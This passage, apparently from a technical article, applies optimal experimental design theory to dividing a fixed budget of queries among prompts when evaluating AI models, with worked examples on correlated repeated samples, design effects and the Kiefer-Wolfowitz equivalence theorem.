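# Allocating a fixed budget of evaluation queries across prompts with optimal design theory when one model's repeated samples are correlated

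## The allocation problem and the ideas it needs

Developers, researchers and regulators evaluate AI models by sending them prompts and scoring the answers. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators often send each prompt several times and average the scores. Each request takes time or money, so evaluators have to decide how many requests each prompt gets. Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to divide a limited number of observations among conditions, such as prompts, to make the estimates as precise as possible.

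Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 500 queries to test one model on 100 prompts. A query (or call) is one request to the model on one prompt, returning one scored response. Sending five queries to every prompt can be a poor use of the budget. If the model always passes or always fails each of 80 prompts and passes the other 20 half the time, repeated queries on the 80 add no information. An evaluator who knew which prompts were which could send one query to each of the 80 and 21 to each of the other 20, still using 500 in total. The standard error of the average score over those 100 prompts, meaning its typical error from chance, would fall from 1 percentage point to about 0.5.

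Suppose we divide B queries among K prompts. Prompt i receives n_i queries, and its weight w_i = n_i/B is its share of the budget. If we divide 500 queries equally among 100 prompts, then n_i = 5 and w_i = 0.01 for every prompt.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and then a decoder typically picks the next token with a pseudo-random number generator. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score/temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice is. If two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is picked 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 97% of the time at temperature 0.3. Each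 chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a small early difference can grow into a different answer, or a different action if the model is operating tools.

The system that runs the model also adds variation. Hydari and Iqbal list the mix of requests processed together, numerical precision, routing and changes of model version, all of which can shift the probabilities before sampling. Outputs can differ even at temperature 0, where the decoder takes the top-scoring token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave different outputs to exact repeats roughly a quarter of the time, while the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so under a tenth of the time.

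Fresh random draws make the answers to one prompt independent of each other. If the evaluator instead fixes the generator's starting state and everything else stays the same, all five queries return the same answer, and four of them are wasted. Serving conditions may push several answers in the same direction at once, which would make those answers partly correlated.

Scoring turns each response into a number. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write Python solutions to recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, and submitted each solution to the site's judge. Accepted solutions scored 1, and wrong answers, crashes, timeouts and responses without usable code scored 0. For pass/fail scores like these, if a model passes prompt i with probability q_i, the sampling noise (the variation between that model's responses to the same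 prompt) has variance σ_i² = q_i(1 − q_i). This variance is 0.25 when the model passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails.

### Variance, correlation and effective sample size

The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean. If n scores are independent and each has variance σ², their mean has variance σ²/n. If a model passes a prompt half the time, each pass/fail score has variance 0.25, so the mean of five independent scores has variance 0.25/5 = 0.05 and a standard error of 0.22. Halving that standard error requires twenty queries in total.

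The formula requires independence because the variance of a sum also includes a covariance term: Var(x + y) = Var(x) + Var(y) + 2 Cov(x, y). The covariance, Cov(x, y), is the average product of the two scores' deviations from their means. It is positive when the scores tend to be high together and low together. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

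Repeated scores can be correlated even when the prompt is the only thing they share. Suppose half the prompts in a large pool are easy for the model (success probability 0.9) and half are hard (0.1), and the evaluator picks a prompt at random and queries it twice. Each score taken alone is 1 half the time, so its variance is 0.25. Both scores are 1 with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, whereas two independent scores would both be 1 with probability 0.25. The covariance is the difference, 0.16, and the correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

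Statisticians write this as score = overall mean + prompt effect + sampling noise. The prompt effect is a deviation shared by all responses to one prompt, with variance τ². The intraclass correlation is its share of the total variance:

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

In the example τ² = 0.16 and the noise variance is 0.09, which gives 0.64 again.

With n queries on each prompt, the variance of the overall mean is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the answers were independent. This factor is called the design effect. For five queries per prompt and ρ = 0.64, it is 3.56. The effective sample size per prompt, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), is 5/3.56 = 1.4, so five answers to one prompt provide about as much information about the pool as 1.4 answers to separate prompts. The standard error of the pool average from 100 prompts and 500 queries is 4.2 percentage points. Querying 500 different prompts once each would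 reduce it to 2.2. More repeats help very little because the effective sample size per prompt cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.56 here.

Correlations this high do occur. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows how this can make repeated calls less useful than varied ones. In that study, AI models rated language learners' replies, and a coefficient between 0 and 1 measured how reliably the ratings distinguished the replies. Running one prompt wording on one model five times raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models gave 0.88.

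All of this assumes that the evaluator cares about the wider pool. If the evaluator cares only about the 100 prompts, their differences in difficulty are part of what is being measured, and only the sampling noise counts as error.

### The information matrix

Often the evaluator wants more than an average. Suppose each prompt has a difficulty x_i, scaled from −1 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and the expected score follows a straight line, β₀ + β₁x_i. The line has two regression parameters (m = 2), and each prompt has a feature vector f_i = (1, x_i)ᵀ. Assume for now that all queries are independent and have the same noise variance σ². (Pass/fail scores break the equal-variance part, since q(1 − q) changes along the line.)

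One query on prompt i then contributes the matrix f_i f_iᵀ/σ², whose rows before dividing by σ² are (1, x_i) and (x_i, x_i²). The contributions add up to the information matrix:

M = (1/σ²) Σ n_i f_i f_iᵀ = (B/σ²) Σ w_i f_i f_iᵀ

M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the best linear unbiased estimator. This estimator has the smallest variance of all estimators that are linear (weighted sums of the scores) and unbiased (right on average). Under the assumptions just made, it is ordinary least squares.

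Inverting M gives the variance of the estimated slope, σ²/(BV), where V = Σ w_i x_i² − (Σ w_i x_i)² is the weighted variance of the difficulties. If 100 prompts have difficulties spaced evenly from −1 to 1 and each gets five queries, V is 0.34. If the easiest and hardest prompts get 250 queries each instead, V is 1. With σ² = 0.2, this change reduces the standard error of the slope from 0.034 to 0.020. The even allocation would need about 1,470 queries, rather than 500, to reach the same standard error.

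Because M is a matrix, comparing designs requires reducing it to one number. D-optimality maximises the determinant of M, which makes the joint uncertainty region for the parameters as small as possible. G-optimality minimises the largest variance of any predicted score, and c-optimality minimises the variance of one chosen linear combination of the parameters, such as the slope. For the straight line, placing half the queries at each end is optimal under the D and G criteria, and under the c criterion for the slope. In most other problems, the best design depends on the criterion.

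### Exact and approximate designs

An exact design is a list of whole numbers n_i that sum to B. There are roughly 10¹¹⁵ ways to spread 500 queries over 100 prompts, too many to try, and the best list can change shape when the budget changes by one. *Efficient rounding of approximate designs* (Pukelsheim and Rieder, 1992) gives the example of fitting a straight line under G-optimality, which minimizes the largest prediction variance. The best exact design puts half the observations at each end when their number is even, and puts the extra one in the middle when it is odd. With three observations, the largest prediction variance is 0.83σ² if one is at each end and one in the middle, compared with σ² if two are at one end and one at the other.

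An approximate design is a set of weights w_i that sum to one and need not correspond to whole numbers of queries. Pronzato (2008), in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*, reaches this definition by writing the repeats at each point as a proportion of all observations, then dropping the requirement that the proportions come from whole numbers. *Computing optimal experimental designs with respect to a compound Bayes risk criterion* (2017) describes this as a continuous relaxation.

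The relaxation helps because any two sets of weights can be mixed. For example, mixing 30% of one design with 70% of another gives a new design, whose information matrix is the same mixture of the two original matrices. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, use this to show that if no small change to a design increases the logarithm of the determinant of M, the design is optimal. A computer can therefore approach the optimum through a series of small improvements. The optimal weights also don't depend on the budget, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that a suitable whole-number version loses only a fraction of order 1/B.

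For exact designs, there is no comparable way to know when to stop searching. *Fast Computation of Highly G-optimal Exact Designs via Particle Swarm Optimization* (2022) points out that no general theory certifies an exact design as optimal, so researchers publish the best one they have found, and others may later improve on it.

Optimal weights also tend to concentrate on a few prompts. Pronzato shows that m(m + 1)/2 + 1 distinct points are always enough, so a straight line needs at most four, however many prompts are available. The straight-line optimum above uses two prompts and repeats each 250 times.

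### History, and the assumption of independence

The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith posed the problem in her doctoral research, asking how to choose observations so that "a limited number of them may give the maximum amount of knowledge". In *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values* (1918), she looked for the design with the smallest worst-case prediction error, now called G-optimality, and found it for polynomial curves up to the sixth degree. Such designs leave no points for checking whether the curve has the right form, so she also looked for compromises that spread some observations across the range. According to Lohr (2025), in *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*, the paper went largely unnoticed for 40 years. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) credits the first exposition of the modern theory to a 1959 paper by the American statistician Jack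 Kiefer. Kiefer presented it for open discussion, and Wynn (1992), in *Introduction to Kiefer (1959)*, recalls the occasion as a clash of statistical cultures. Kiefer treated a design as a measure, a distribution of effort over the possible conditions. He and Jacob Wolfowitz applied the idea the same year in *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959). To estimate the leading coefficient of a cubic curve on the range −1 to 1, the best design puts 1/6 of the observations at each end and 1/3 at each of ±1/2. The usual equally spaced plans need over 38% more observations for the same precision. In 1960 the two proved the equivalence theorem, which gives a condition that can be checked point by point and holds exactly when a design is optimal.

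That theorem assumes uncorrelated observations with a common variance. Pronzato's survey also assumes independent errors, and he writes that correlated ones "would deserve a special treatment". In one of his examples, an optimal schedule of eight blood samples for a drug study takes two samples at each of four times, which makes sense only if two samples taken at the same moment have independent errors.

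Repeated answers from one AI model can fail to be independent in several ways. Prompts may have their own effects that the regression line does not capture. The answers may share a model effect, a deviation common to all responses of one model. There may also be call dependence, correlation that remains when both the prompt and the model are held fixed. Zhou and colleagues assume their data have no call dependence, but warn that caching by the provider or drift in the service would create it. They sent all five runs of a problem in one batch job and could not have detected a correlation between runs that stayed constant throughout.

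Even a modest correlation can reverse the ranking of two designs. In the straight-line example with σ² = 0.2, if each prompt's true success rate deviates from the line by about 14 percentage points, then τ² = 0.02 and ρ = 0.09. Five queries on each of 100 prompts then estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.042. The design that looked optimal, 250 queries on each of two prompts, has a standard error of 0.102, because measuring two prompts very precisely doesn't average out their deviations from the line. Standard theory adds up information from independent observations. When one model answers every query, the observations are correlated, so an evaluator needs to know which of the theory's results (the weights, the equivalence theorem, the rounding rules) still hold.

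## Choosing what the score should estimate

Whether repeated answers count as correlated depends on what the evaluator wants the score to estimate. Five answers to one prompt are independent measurements of its success probability if the evaluator is interested only in the prompts at hand, but they are correlated through the prompt effect if the evaluator is interested in further prompts of the same kind.

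The covariance of two answers to one prompt has two parts:

Cov(y₁, y₂) = (average covariance with the prompt held fixed) + (variance of the success probabilities across prompts)

If the calls are independent, the first part is zero. The second part, τ², counts only when the evaluator treats the prompts as random draws.

The score here is the equally weighted mean, which averages the responses to each prompt and then averages the K results. Every prompt counts the same, even if some get more queries. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace this kind of score to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century approach that treats all questions as equally informative about ability. Item response theory instead models the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the features of each question. Under that theory, two models with the same average can get different ability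 estimates if they fail on different questions.

### This model on these prompts

The narrowest target is the model's average success probability on the K prompts at hand. The mean of n_i independent answers to prompt i has variance σ_i²/n_i. Averaging K such means gives

Variance = Σ σ_i²/(K²n_i)

Differences in difficulty between prompts don't appear in this formula, and the variance approaches zero as the queries increase. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every run then scores exactly 50%, so there is no sampling noise. A formula that treats the problems as random draws would still give a standard error of 5 percentage points for 100 problems.

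### The same model on new prompts

If the K prompts are a random sample from a large pool and the evaluator wants the average over the pool, the luck of the draw adds τ²/K:

Variance = τ²/K + Σ σ_i²/(K²n_i)

More queries shrink only the second term.

Take K = 100, five queries per prompt, a mean score of 0.6 and ρ = 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues found for 14 models on their programming problems. A single response has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.744 × 0.24 = 0.179 is τ², and the remaining 0.061 is sampling noise. The standard error, in percentage points, is

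- 1.1 for these prompts: √(0.061/500)
- 4.4 for new prompts: √(0.179/100 + 0.061/500)
- 2.2 if the evaluator pools all 500 responses as independent: √(0.24/500)

The pooled figure is twice as large as it should be for these prompts, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty between prompts as noise. For new prompts it is half as large as it should be, because it treats 500 responses to 100 prompts as if they came from 500 different prompts.

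Zhou and colleagues found almost the same factors in their data. The pooled interval was 1.96 times too wide for the fixed problem set and 2.05 times too narrow for new problems (both medians). They also simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three models to see how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true value. The pooled interval contained the wider pool's average only 60% to 72% of the time. The interval designed for the fixed set contained that set's average 91% to 95% of the time, but it contained the wider pool's average only 12% to 48% of the time.

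The target also affects how much reallocating queries can reduce the standard error. In the earlier example with 80 predictable prompts and 20 uncertain ones, moving queries to the uncertain prompts cut the standard error from 1 point to 0.5. Suppose the model always passes half of the 80 and always fails the other half. If the score should estimate performance on new prompts, the same reallocation only reduces the standard error from 4.6 points to 4.5, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which prompts the evaluator drew.

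Some targets lie in between. If the 100 prompts in the worked example are a random sample from a bank of 400, and the evaluator cares only about the bank, the τ²/K term is multiplied by 1 − 100/400, and the standard error is 3.8 points. If the evaluator tests the whole bank, the term disappears.

Wording is another intermediate case. Jo and Wilson point out that benchmark authors choose their questions but usually give each one a single phrasing. To estimate how the model handles the same questions in other people's words, an evaluator has to add a variance for phrasing, divided by K, even though the questions stay fixed.

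### Other models and training runs

A researcher may want to draw a conclusion about a way of training models from one model trained that way. The score then also contains a model effect, which raises or lowers all the answers of that model together. If its variance is ω²,

Variance = ω² + τ²/K + Σ σ_i²/(K²n_i)

The τ²/K term drops out if the conclusion concerns only these prompts. Adding queries or prompts does not reduce ω², but averaging the scores of J independently trained models reduces it to ω²/J. If the standard deviation between similar models is 3 points, including ω² raises the standard error in the worked example from 4.4 to 5.3 points for new prompts, and from 1.1 to 3.2 points for these prompts.

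Differences between training runs can be large. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores across runs that differ only in their random seed, and data-order noise as the same measure across runs that differ only in the order of the training documents. Retraining large models to measure this noise costs too much, so the paper instead uses the variation among the last checkpoints (saved versions) of a single run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with new seeds, keeping the data, settings and benchmark the same. Sampling error for the 1,000 test items was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

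Repeated queries to one model can't reveal how much scores vary between training seeds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that a new sampling seed acts separately on each question, so its effects average out across questions. A new training seed can shift the scores on many questions together, and averaging across questions doesn't remove those shifts.

Other parts of the setup can act like a model effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines the instruction wording and the AI model that grades the answers. If every question shares one wording and one grader, adding questions doesn't average out the effect of either. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals became less reliable as the number of questions grew, because they narrowed around a score that was off by a constant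 amount.

Agent benchmarks show how much a score's reliability can depend on what it is meant to estimate. An agent completes multi-step tasks using a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks using a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models regardless of scaffold. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks tried each model with too few scaffolds.

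Many evaluators don't need ω². A company deciding whether to deploy a model, for example, cares only about that model. Messing also treats the model as fixed, arguing that researchers usually choose their models deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of them.

### Calls that depend on one another

Call dependence gives answers to one prompt a correlation r even when the prompt and the model are fixed. The design effect then applies with r in place of ρ. For this model on these prompts,

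Variance = Σ σ_i²[1 + (n_i − 1)r]/(K²n_i)

Unlike ρ, r increases the error even if the evaluator cares only about these prompts. In the worked example, r = 0.1 raises the standard error for these prompts from 1.1 points to 1.3, and r = 0.5 raises it to 1.9. If r = 1, all five answers to a prompt are identical and the standard error is 2.5, the same as with one query per prompt. The effect is much smaller for new prompts, where even r = 1 raises the standard error only from 4.4 points to 4.9.

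Dependence is easy to miss because it makes the five answers more alike. The evaluator therefore estimates a smaller σ_i², even though the true variance of their mean has gone up.

One possible cause is that the service changes over time. Averaging repeated queries usually assumes that the distribution of outputs stays the same, as *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 deployments on two days, with five runs a day. For 13 of them, labels differed no more between days than within a day. The exception was Google's gemini-3.8-flash, which the study reached by two routes. Within each day, it gave each prompt the same label in all five runs, so a test on a single day would have shown no variation. Between the two days, however, the label changed on one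 prompt through one route and on two prompts through the other.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) found no such day effect. Its team first attributed differences between rankings from identical requests to overnight drift, but a follow-up showed that the rankings matched exactly about as often within a day (0.805) as across days (0.800). Caching can also contribute to variation. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), the state of the server's cache changed the steps that agents took in a majority of episodes under several configurations, so some of the variation that evaluators attribute to a model may come from the serving system.

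A condition that lasts all day is part of the target if the evaluator wants to know how the service performs today. But if the evaluator wants the model's average performance over a year, that condition makes today's answers correlated, and spreading the calls over many days helps more than adding calls today. The formula above also assumes that answers to different prompts are independent. A bad day that lowers every score acts like a model effect, and adding prompts on that day won't remove it.

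### Data variance and prediction variance

The split between prompt differences and sampling noise entered AI evaluation largely through Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which treats benchmark questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. With one answer to each of K questions, the variance of the mean is (τ² + average σ_i²)/K. With n answers per question, the σ_i² term becomes σ_i²/n, and Miller advises increasing n until this is small compared with τ². When success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, τ² is 1/12 and the average σ_i² is 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

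Miller also advised clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups. The method adds to the usual variance the products of deviations for every pair of scores in the same group, so scores that rise and fall together widen the margin of error. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. With Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error on DROP was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary 0.44. Miller warned that pooling repeated answers to one question breaks the independence assumption in the same way. In the worked example, treating each prompt as a cluster changes the pooled 2.2 points to 4.4, which is correct for new prompts.

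Wang calls the two components data variance and prediction variance:

Total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance is the variance of the success probabilities across questions, τ². Prediction variance is the average σ_i². Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured both for the difference in score between two models that had answered the same questions, and repeated this for many pairs. Prediction variance was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data variance was typically less than half of that from prediction variance. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, it was about one-sixth of that from prediction variance when he compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint.

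Wang's result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that differences between prompts account for about three-quarters of the variance, because Zhou and colleagues studied one model's score and Wang studied the difference between two. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and this shared difficulty cancels when their scores are subtracted. If two models have the variances in the worked example and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, the data variance of the difference is 2 × 0.179 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.036, while the two prediction variances add up to 0.123. An evaluator who compares two models on the same prompts can therefore gain much more from repeated queries than one who wants a single model's score on new prompts.

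Wang illustrates the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, with models that solve about half of them. If the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem, two models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Pairing the scores or averaging many answers lowers the threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

He also found a rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the average score. If the two scores were independent, it would be 1.4 times as large. Wang explains the rule by assuming that both models have the same success probability on each question and that these probabilities follow a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p). Half of each score's variance is then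 data variance, which cancels in the difference, and the two remaining halves add up to the variance of one score.

Changing the temperature shifts variance between the data and prediction components. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total barely changed. Miller had predicted this and advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, success probabilities on true/false questions are evenly spread, and temperature 0 turns every probability above one-half into 1 and every other into 0. Prediction variance disappears, but data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Changing the temperature can also change the average score, in which case the evaluator is estimating a different quantity.

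### Is a benchmark a sample or the thing itself?

Wang argues that most people use benchmarks to learn about an underlying ability, so they have to account for the choice of questions. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right, model B gets 52, and each model repeats its own answers every time. There is no prediction noise, yet another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Wang accepts a fixed-set target only where the particular questions matter in themselves, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. He calls the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, "incorrect" because they include only prediction noise. By contrast, *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs but warns readers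 not to use them as margins of error for the scores. They leave out the larger uncertainty from the choice of items.

The best argument for the fixed set is that nobody drew the questions at random. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent public problems that met their criteria, so their set is a census of one period. For this reason, they call treating the problems as a sample from a wider population an idealization, and they report both kinds of interval. Ye adds that anyone repeating the evaluation would use the same problems, so the spread of difficulty between them isn't sampling noise. The fixed set is a natural target for reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a bank of questions. It also allows much more precise estimates. Ye simulated tests with 1,000 problems and estimated a smoothed version of the share of problems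 that a model can ever solve. For the fixed set, the typical interval narrowed from 0.149 with 32 runs per problem to 0.032 with 512. For the wider population, the interval would have been 0.057 even if all 1,000 success probabilities were known exactly.

The disagreement is partly about how people use scores. Ye agrees that broader questions, such as whether a training method narrows the range of problems a model can solve, usually call for a population estimate. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy" and leaves the choice to the evaluator. In NIST's tests of 22 models, some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

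The population target suits most published scores better, because readers usually take a score as evidence about tasks outside the benchmark. But τ²/K accounts only for the variation from drawing problems at random. If the benchmark's problems are unusually hard, or the model saw them in training, the score may be too low or too high for the wider pool, and the standard error won't include that bias. The fixed-set interval applies only to the problems in the benchmark, so it doesn't depend on how they were chosen. An evaluator with at least two independent answers per prompt can estimate both variances and report both intervals.

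For dividing queries among a given set of prompts, the choice matters less than this dispute suggests. Neither τ²/K nor ω² contains n_i, so they stay the same however the evaluator divides the budget. If call dependence is equally strong for every prompt, the variance for these prompts is

(1 − r) Σ σ_i²/(K²n_i) + r Σ σ_i²/K²

and only the first sum depends on the n_i. As long as r is below 1, the allocation that minimizes Σ σ_i²/n_i is therefore best for all four targets. This holds for an equally weighted mean over a fixed list of prompts. It breaks down if r differs between prompts, if the evaluator can buy new prompts instead of repeats, or if the score is a regression slope, as in the earlier example where 250 queries on each of two prompts went from the best design to one of the worst.

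## Finding the best allocation when samples are independent

Minimizing Σ σ_i²/n_i is the right goal for a mean score. Slopes and predicted scores need other formulas, but approximate design theory uses the same procedure for all these targets. The evaluator picks a function of the information matrix, finds weights that optimize it, and then uses the equivalence theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz to check, prompt by prompt, that no other weights would do better.

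Pass/fail scores violate the theorem's assumption of equal noise variances, but we can fix this by rescaling. As Pronzato notes, we can divide the expected score on prompt i, and therefore its feature vector f_i, by σ_i. If we also divide the responses by σ_i, they all have noise variance 1, so the theorem applies.

For independent queries, the information matrix per query is

M(w) = Σ w_i f_i f_iᵀ/σ_i²

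and B queries provide B·M(w). The check uses one number for each prompt:

d_i = f_iᵀ M(w)⁻¹ f_i/σ_i²

The variance of the predicted score on prompt i is f_iᵀ M(w)⁻¹ f_i/B. The standardized variance, d_i, is this variance multiplied by B and divided by σ_i². It measures the prediction's uncertainty relative to the noise in a single response to the same prompt.

### The equivalence theorem

For any weights w with an invertible M(w), these statements are either all true or all false:

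- w maximizes log det M(w), which makes it D-optimal.
- w minimizes the largest d_i.
- The largest d_i equals m, the number of regression parameters.

Finding the largest d_i involves only the design w, and for 100 prompts it means computing 100 numbers. Testing D-optimality directly would mean comparing w with every other design.

The proof begins with an average. If we weight each d_i by w_i, the sum is

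Σ w_i d_i = trace(M⁻¹ Σ w_i f_i f_iᵀ/σ_i²) = trace(M⁻¹M) = m

The largest d_i is at least as big as this average, so it cannot fall below m in any design. A design whose largest d_i equals m therefore minimizes the largest d_i. In such a design, every prompt that receives queries has d_i = m, because otherwise the average would fall below m.

Now suppose we take a small fraction δ of the budget from all prompts, in proportion to their weights, and give it to prompt i. The information matrix becomes (1 − δ)M + δ f_i f_iᵀ/σ_i², and its determinant is

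(1 − δ)^(m−1) (1 − δ + δd_i) det M

The logarithm of this expression has slope d_i − m at δ = 0, so moving a few queries to prompt i raises log det M if d_i is above m and lowers it if d_i is below m. A D-optimal design therefore has no d_i above m, and its largest d_i equals m.

The slope only describes small changes, and concavity extends the argument to large ones. The logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the matrix, so along a straight line between two designs it never rises above its tangent. For any other design v, this gives

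log det M(v) ≤ log det M(w) + Σ v_i d_i − m

where the d_i are those of w. If none of them exceeds m, then Σ v_i d_i − m is zero or less, and v can't beat w.

Minimizing the largest d_i is also enough to make a design D-optimal. A D-optimal design always exists, and its largest d_i is m, so m is the smallest maximum any design can reach. A design that minimizes the largest d_i must therefore reach m, so it passes the check. Kiefer and Wolfowitz also show that all D-optimal designs have the same information matrix, even if their weights differ.

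The independence assumption matters mainly in the formula for M, before the proof starts. When queries are independent, the information from each one adds up. If call dependence gives answers to the same prompt a correlation r, n answers carry information n/(σ_i²[1 + (n − 1)r]) about that prompt instead of n/σ_i². With r = 0.5, the second answer adds only a third as much information as the first.

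The proof relies on M being linear in the weights. Linearity makes the weighted average of the d_i equal to m, and it lets us write the matrix after a small shift as a mixture of the old matrix and the contribution of one prompt. If each repeated sample of a prompt adds less information than the last, neither step holds in this form. The concavity of log det still holds, because it is a property of matrices and doesn't depend on any assumption about the scores.

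Independence also makes the best weights the same for any budget B. Since log det(B·M(w)) = m log B + log det M(w), changing B adds the same constant for every design, so the best weights for 100 queries are also the best for 10,000. With correlated repeats, the information each query adds depends on how many queries its prompt receives, so the best weights can change with the budget.

### A straight line through five difficulties

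Consider five prompts with difficulties x_i of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their expected scores are linear in difficulty, so f_i = (1, x_i)ᵀ and m = 2. The noise variance σ² is the same for every prompt, so it cancels out of d_i and we can set it to 1.

With equal weights of 0.2, M has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The standardized variance is 1 + 2x², which equals 3, 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 at the five prompts. The average is 2, as it has to be, but the variance at the two end prompts exceeds 2, so equal weights fail the check. Moving queries toward the ends would improve the allocation.

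If half the queries go to the prompt with difficulty −1 and half to the prompt with difficulty 1, M is the identity matrix and the standardized variance is 1 + x². Its values at the five prompts are 2, 1.25, 1, 1.25 and 2. None exceeds 2, so the design is D-optimal. It would stay D-optimal if we added more prompts with difficulties between −1 and 1, because 1 + x² is at most 2 for all of them.

The equal split between the ends follows from a more general result. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that if a D-optimal design uses exactly m points, it gives them equal weights. With m points, the determinant of M is a constant times the product of the weights, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The noise variances affect only the constant, so if the D-optimal design for a straight line uses two prompts, each gets half the queries, even if one is much noisier.

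D-efficiency compares a design w with the optimal design w*. It is (det M(w)/det M(w*))^(1/m), which equals the fraction of w's queries that w* would need to reach the same determinant. Equal weights have a D-efficiency of √0.5 = 0.71, so 500 queries spread evenly give the same determinant as about 354 queries at the ends.

If a design fails the check, its D-efficiency is still at least m/(largest d_i), a bound the evaluator can compute without knowing the optimal design. D-efficiency is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of M(w)⁻¹M(w*). That geometric mean can't exceed the eigenvalues' ordinary mean, which is at most (largest d_i)/m. For equal weights, the bound is 2/3, slightly below the true value of 0.71.

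Pronzato describes a geometric version of the same problem, which is to find the smallest ellipsoid centered at the origin that contains all the vectors f_i/σ_i. For the five difficulties, these vectors are (1, x_i). The smallest ellipse is a circle of radius √2, which passes through (1, −1) and (1, 1) and has the other three points inside. The optimal design puts queries only on prompts whose vectors lie on the boundary.

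### Computing the weights

Guessing the answer works for a straight line but rarely for 100 prompts with several features each. The simplest general method is the multiplicative algorithm, which Silvey, Titterington and Torsney proposed in 1978. It starts with a positive weight on every prompt and repeats one update:

w_i ← w_i d_i/m

Prompts with d_i above m gain weight and the others lose it. The new weights add up to one automatically, because Σ w_i d_i = m. This is how the algorithm proceeds from equal weights in the five-difficulty example:

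| Step | Weight at each of ±1 | Weight at each of ±0.5 | Weight at 0 | Largest d_i | D-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 2.48 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.103 | 0.050 | 2.26 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.068 | 0.025 | 2.14 | 0.93 |

After ten steps the largest d_i is 2.004 and the D-efficiency is 99.8%. The determinant never decreases at any step, and the equivalence theorem provides the stopping rule. *D-optimal designs via a cocktail algorithm* (Yu, 2009) stops when the largest d_i divided by m is at most 1 + ε, with ε = 10⁻⁶.

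The algorithm can be slow when prompts are similar. Yu explains that two similar prompts have nearly the same d_i, so the ratio of their weights barely changes at each step. With 100 difficulties spaced evenly from −1 to 1, the second-hardest prompt should end up with no queries, but near the optimum it loses only 2% of its weight per step, so halving that weight takes about 34 steps.

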